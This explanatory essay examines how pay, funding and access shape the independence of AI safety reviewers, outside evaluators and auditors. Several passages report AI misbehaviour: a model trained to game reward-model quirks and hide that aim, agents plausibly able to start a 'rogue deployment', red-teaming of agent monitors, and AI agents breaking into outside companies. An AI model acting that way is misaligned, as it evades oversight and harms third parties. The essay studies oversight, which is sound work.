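California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI company could start from the same definition of a safety employee when choosing whom to pay in cash.

A company may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports on to officers and directors at least once a quarter.

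SB 53 deals fairly well with the difficulty of proving retaliation. An employee must show that their report probably contributed to a dismissal or other penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. An officer like Lieutenant Colonel Rubens, who suspected that he had been denied a promotion because of his rulings, had no such rule to help him.

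The act has two large gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk from a model that misleads its users, which a reviewer might object to, may fall outside that definition. The act also protects people who report a danger, but most of a reviewer's work is ordinary disagreement about whether a test result is good enough. A reviewer who recommends waiting three weeks, loses the argument and later gets a poor rating may not have made a report that the act protects.

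The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses reviewers' everyday incentives more directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists several signs of such a culture, including that risk staff have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. Other signs are that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that companies do not retaliate, including through negative evaluations, against people who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

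The code mentions negative evaluations, which improves on the American aviation law's narrow ban on interference. But it offers these measures as examples, and a company could sign it while still paying every reviewer in shares. The rule on pay for control staff at European banks is much more specific. The anonymous surveys could be useful if companies published the results. The public learned the results of Boeing's survey on undue pressure only through a whistleblower.

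Companies also have their own policies on raising concerns. OpenAI published its policy in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 lets staff anonymously report violations of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Because that officer also helped decide on releases, reports about the officer were to go to the board. In February 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which could help someone who is unsure and does not want to accuse a colleague. Anthropic promises not to retaliate, but it also judges whether it has kept that promise. Outside evaluators, whom OpenAI has begun to admit to its laboratories, do not work for the reviewers' managers and could ask reviewers about retaliation.

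### Microsoft's bonuses for security

Microsoft has tried to change the incentives of the executives above its reviewers. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems. A US government review board concluded in 2024 that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft then tied one-third of the individual-performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses to their work on cybersecurity, starting in July 2024. It also made security part of every employee's performance review.

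This could help a security engineer who wants to delay a product, because the executive who hears the request now has a financial reason to consider it. But like Boeing's bonus for product safety, its effect depends on how good the measure is. An executive could complete every planned security improvement and still miss the weakness that the next attacker uses.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79 million, most of it in shares.

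## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

Outside evaluators have no launch date to meet and usually own no shares that would lose value if a model failed its tests. But they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and developers are mostly free to refuse. The field is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employ a few hundred people full-time to assess the most advanced AI. METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety policies, had 21 to 50 staff. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

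### How METR depends on companies that do not pay it

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says that donors pay for nearly all of its work and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated post by Elizabeth Barnes of METR, describes a looser rule, under which METR was open to such donations if they came from people who were not senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. METR has enough funding to refuse these donations, having announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months in August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

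AI companies give METR free use of their models, which Barnes listed among METR's conflicting incentives. Several provide this access for METR's general research, even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. A company that took offense could withdraw it, which would set back much of METR's work, and METR would have to wait for the public release of each of that company's new models before testing it.

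The right to publish is another source of pressure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and how their staff used them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to stop.

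Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. For this report, the companies had no veto, but any of them could leave the project silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. They could also remove such information, and METR mentioned removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions but disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected these terms and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

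Careful authors drop claims that the evidence does not support, but an evaluator may demand firmer proof for criticism than for praise, which has the same effect as re-examining only a reviewer's refusals. A company's ability to withdraw without readers being told is more worrying. If a fifth company had seen alarming results and left, readers would have received a report on the other four without learning that the worst case was missing.

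METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality and a rule that staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Companies would probably share much less without such a rule, but it means that METR's silence about a company is not evidence that METR has seen nothing troubling.

An evaluator that works repeatedly with the same company has more to lose by criticizing it. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and it has evaluated several OpenAI models before release. It has still published criticism of both companies. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and employees of METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. METR says they found new vulnerabilities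 at both companies. This is good evidence that METR can report faults, though the companies had invited it to look for them. A finding that forced a company to cancel a release would be a much harder test of the relationship.

Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they evaluate. METR recruits from the same small pool of researchers as AI companies do, and METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Good pay gives its staff less reason to leave, but an AI company can also offer equity, which a nonprofit cannot match. As with drug reviewers, it is hard to tell whether the prospect of such a job makes evaluators more lenient or more thorough.

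An evaluator's donors can also have a financial stake in the companies it rates. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, reports that Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that scores AI companies on safety. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times. The scores may be fair, but a reader would want to know about the investment before relying on them.

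### A government evaluator that needs permission

Taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, so it does not need company fees or private donors. It says it tests leading models before release and advises the UK government on their risks. But it too relies on companies' consent. The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". That work is meant partly to inform governments and partly to help the companies make their systems more secure.

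These aims usually fit together, because a company can fix a weakness only if someone finds it. They could conflict if the institute found a problem that the company did not want to fix. Publishing the finding might inform the public but end the collaboration.

The government also hopes to benefit commercially from AI. The press release about the institute's stronger focus on security announced an agreement between the UK government and Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services and support scientific research. A different government unit negotiated the agreement, and nothing suggests that the agreement has changed a test result. Still, a minister who receives a worrying report about a company may be planning to announce a partnership with it. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that such pressure is more likely to affect senior officials than the people running the tests.

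### Four levels of assurance

An outside evaluation can mean anything from a few weeks of questioning a model to years of inspecting a company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state which kind they have done. They define *frontier AI auditing* as outsiders rigorously checking a developer's practices and its claims about safety and security, with secure access to non-public information. They grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

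| Level | Typical length and access | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors question several versions of a model and see a few internal documents. | $300,000–$600,000 | Differences between written policy and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months. Auditors see some of the model's internal workings, decision records and test logs, and interview staff. | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
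| AAL-3, high | Several years. Auditors can examine any system or decision. | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams make short-notice inspections and check tamper-evident records. | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-4 infeasible at present and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

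An AAL-1 auditor mostly has to take the company's word for what it did. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also read release checklists and ask staff how decisions were really made. An auditor with that access could find out whether managers had overruled a safety reviewer.

The wider scope also guards against what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main chatbot is well protected while employees use a more powerful internal model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which an audit limited to the company's released products would not have covered.

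### Who should pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. They add that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favorable report to bring more work or continued access, as auditors in Gujarat did when factories chose them.

Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs. Banning the whole team from owning shares might leave too few qualified people, since many experts used to work for AI companies and cannot easily sell shares in a private one. Auditors would have to wait out a *cooling-off period* before joining a company they had audited, as would company employees before auditing their old employer. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone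 else's direction. Brundage and colleagues recognize that the lead auditor could then become a front for the former employee, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

Brundage and colleagues' rule against auditors depending heavily on one client would be hard to meet because there are few frontier AI companies. In other fields, the limit for one client is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI.

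The independence rules become stricter as the assurance level rises. The audited company may fund the audit below AAL-3, but from AAL-3 up, someone else must. This makes audits easier to start, but it permits the closest financial ties where the auditor has the least evidence. An AAL-1 auditor who wants to please a client can accept a doubtful explanation without ignoring any documents, because few were available.

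The paper lists several other sources of money, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry and businesses that use AI in risky settings. It does not choose among them because there is little evidence on which works best, but it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. It describes insurers as promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, though this is true only up to the limit of the policy. An insurer that must pay at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $100 billion. A pool like the one in Gujarat would avoid this problem, but whoever ran it would need to care about people outside the industry as well as those in it.

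Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in persuading governments and companies to order more audits. That interest does not make the proposals wrong, and the proposed restrictions on auditors would apply to these authors' own employers.

### Choosing, paying, dismissing and reading

Much of an evaluator's dependence shows in who chooses it, who pays it, who can end its work, and who sees its report. METR's pilot and the full proposal for AAL-3 audits differ on these points.

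| | METR's pilot, early 2026 | Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AAL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Each company decided whether to take part. | Accredited auditors only, with standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, while the companies supplied free access | Someone other than the audited company |
| Who can end the work? | Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information. | An oversight body could withdraw an auditor's credentials, and engagements would last several years. |
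| Who sees the report? | Each company received a private report. The public received a joint one, without the details that companies had removed. | An oversight body and the company's leaders would see everything, and the public a summary. |

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These embedded evaluators can hear about a problem before anyone has written a report on it, but they also get to know the staff they evaluate and may come to see the company's deadlines as reasonable. Because the companies made these promises voluntarily, the evaluators' independence will depend heavily on whether a company can remove one without giving a public reason.

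The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House later that month provides for an external auditor. It is also voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that replaced a strict auditor with a lenient one would therefore risk embarrassment more than punishment.

A law could give an auditor firmer protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US Congress, would create licensed *independent verification organizations* to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued for the act in August 2026, when it was still a bill. They argued that the public knew about that summer's hacking incidents mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months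 before Anthropic noticed.

Freedman and Hadfield expect the law to create a market for verification that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Their article does not address who would choose or pay the verifier. A license keeps out incompetent firms, but if an AI company can pick any licensed firm and pay it directly, the firms may compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's certified auditors did.

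An early version of SB 813, a California bill from 2025, would have made this temptation stronger. It let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. That protection would have made a certificate, and a certifier who granted one easily, worth a great deal of money to developers. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enroll with the state. Enrollment would identify the auditors, but a government would still need a way to learn which ones were good at auditing.

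### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security staff have a similar problem, because a screener may examine bags for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners don't know which images the software has altered. When they report an inserted weapon, the software records a hit and they learn at once that the weapon was artificial. They also learn when they have missed one.

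The airport also has to count false alarms, or a screener could get a perfect score by stopping every bag. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of how well someone tells dangerous cases from harmless ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. The table shows the formula's results for three invented screeners.

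| Screener | Planted weapons caught | Harmless bags stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 2.12 |
| Ben | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| Cara | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

Ana catches more weapons than Ben, but only because she stops more bags. They are equally good at reading X-rays, and Cara is better than both. A rating based only on weapons caught would have scored Ana and Cara the same.

Planted images provide evidence quickly. If Ben sees 200 of them, his measured hit rate will usually be within about 6 percentage points of his true rate, but with 20 images it could easily be off by 15 points or more.

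The method has limits even at airports. A terrorist may hide a bomb in a way that the library of images doesn't include. Planting weapons frequently can also change how carefully people look. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planted images may therefore keep screeners more alert to real weapons, but a test that uses many more of them than the daily routine will make screeners look better than they are.

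### A model with a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a known-answer test that Anthropic's researchers ran in 2025 for people who audit AI models. The researchers trained a model to pursue an aim that its users would not want, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The aim concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers gave the model documents describing supposed quirks in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks, even when this made its answers worse, and to avoid revealing this. The model also exploited other quirks that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. This suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high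 scores from reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

Four teams had three days to identify a model's hidden aim. Three of them could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. They searched the data, studied patterns of activity inside the model and tried to prompt it into revealing the aim. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its replies, as a customer can, and it failed.

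That result supports Brundage and colleagues' view that deeper access allows firmer conclusions, since an AAL-1 audit relies mostly on questioning the model. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and a more skilled team might have succeeded with the same access. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the quirks. There might be no such documents for a harmful aim that arose by accident during ordinary training, so the three successes may overstate how well auditors would do at finding one.

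The game also did not test for false alarms, because the only model in it had a planted aim. Auditors who expect to find a fault may see one in a harmless model. A fuller test would include ordinary models and let the teams answer that they had found nothing wrong.

An oversight body could use tests like this to decide which evaluators keep their licenses, but it would need more than a few. Suppose a strong evaluator finds 90% of planted faults and a weak one finds 60%. In four tests with one planted fault each, the strong evaluator has a 66% chance of finding every fault and the weak one has a 13% chance. In ten tests, their chances of finding at least nine faults are 74% and 5%. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, ten tests as long as an AAL-1 audit would cost $3 million to $6 million per evaluator, so most would have to be shorter.

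A cheaper way to test an auditor would be to alter paperwork, for example so that a decision record no longer matches the release checklist. Someone other than the audited company should choose the faults, since a company that wanted to keep a lenient auditor could choose ones that are easy to find.

These tests measure an evaluator's skill more than its willingness to report a real fault in an important client's model. Secretly rechecking finished audits would come closer to measuring that willingness, because a second team could find what the first left out.

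### Can an evaluation make a company look safer than it is?

Some critics think outside evaluations do harm by giving AI companies credibility they have not earned. A company can announce that independent experts tested its model, and few customers or politicians will read what the experts were able to examine. They also think the company should have to show that its model is safe. Instead, an evaluator has to show that the model is dangerous, and if the evaluator runs out of time, the company releases it.

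METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group would have needed to test the final version and do its own additional training to reliably judge the model's risky abilities. METR also described its early work with AI companies as pilots of informal procedures. The evaluators were open about these limits, but someone who heard only that outsiders had tested GPT-4 would not have known about them.

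A clean report should be more reassuring when the evaluation was more likely to find a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models have a serious hidden fault and that evaluators never report a fault where there is none. If a short evaluation would find 30% of the faults, a clean report lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to about 7%. If a deeper evaluation would find 90%, the chance falls to about 1%. Either evaluation could lead to the same headline about independent testing, but a company that relaxed its other precautions after the short one might well increase the overall danger.

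Defenders of evaluations reply that if evaluators refused to take part, companies would release the same models with less information about them. They also say that evaluators' work has helped bring about laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that lawmakers won't regulate a danger until someone can measure it. Drug regulation in the United States also developed in stages. Earlier laws established the regulator, and in 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before selling it.

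This reply is a persuasive argument for having evaluators, but it does not excuse a company that exaggerates what they found. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, its assurance level and anything the company refused to show. If a company withheld access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavorable conclusion. The report would also lapse when the model or its safeguards changed significantly, so a company could not keep citing an evaluation of an earlier system. Auditors can adopt most of these rules without a new law, but a company that dislikes them can still choose another auditor or none.
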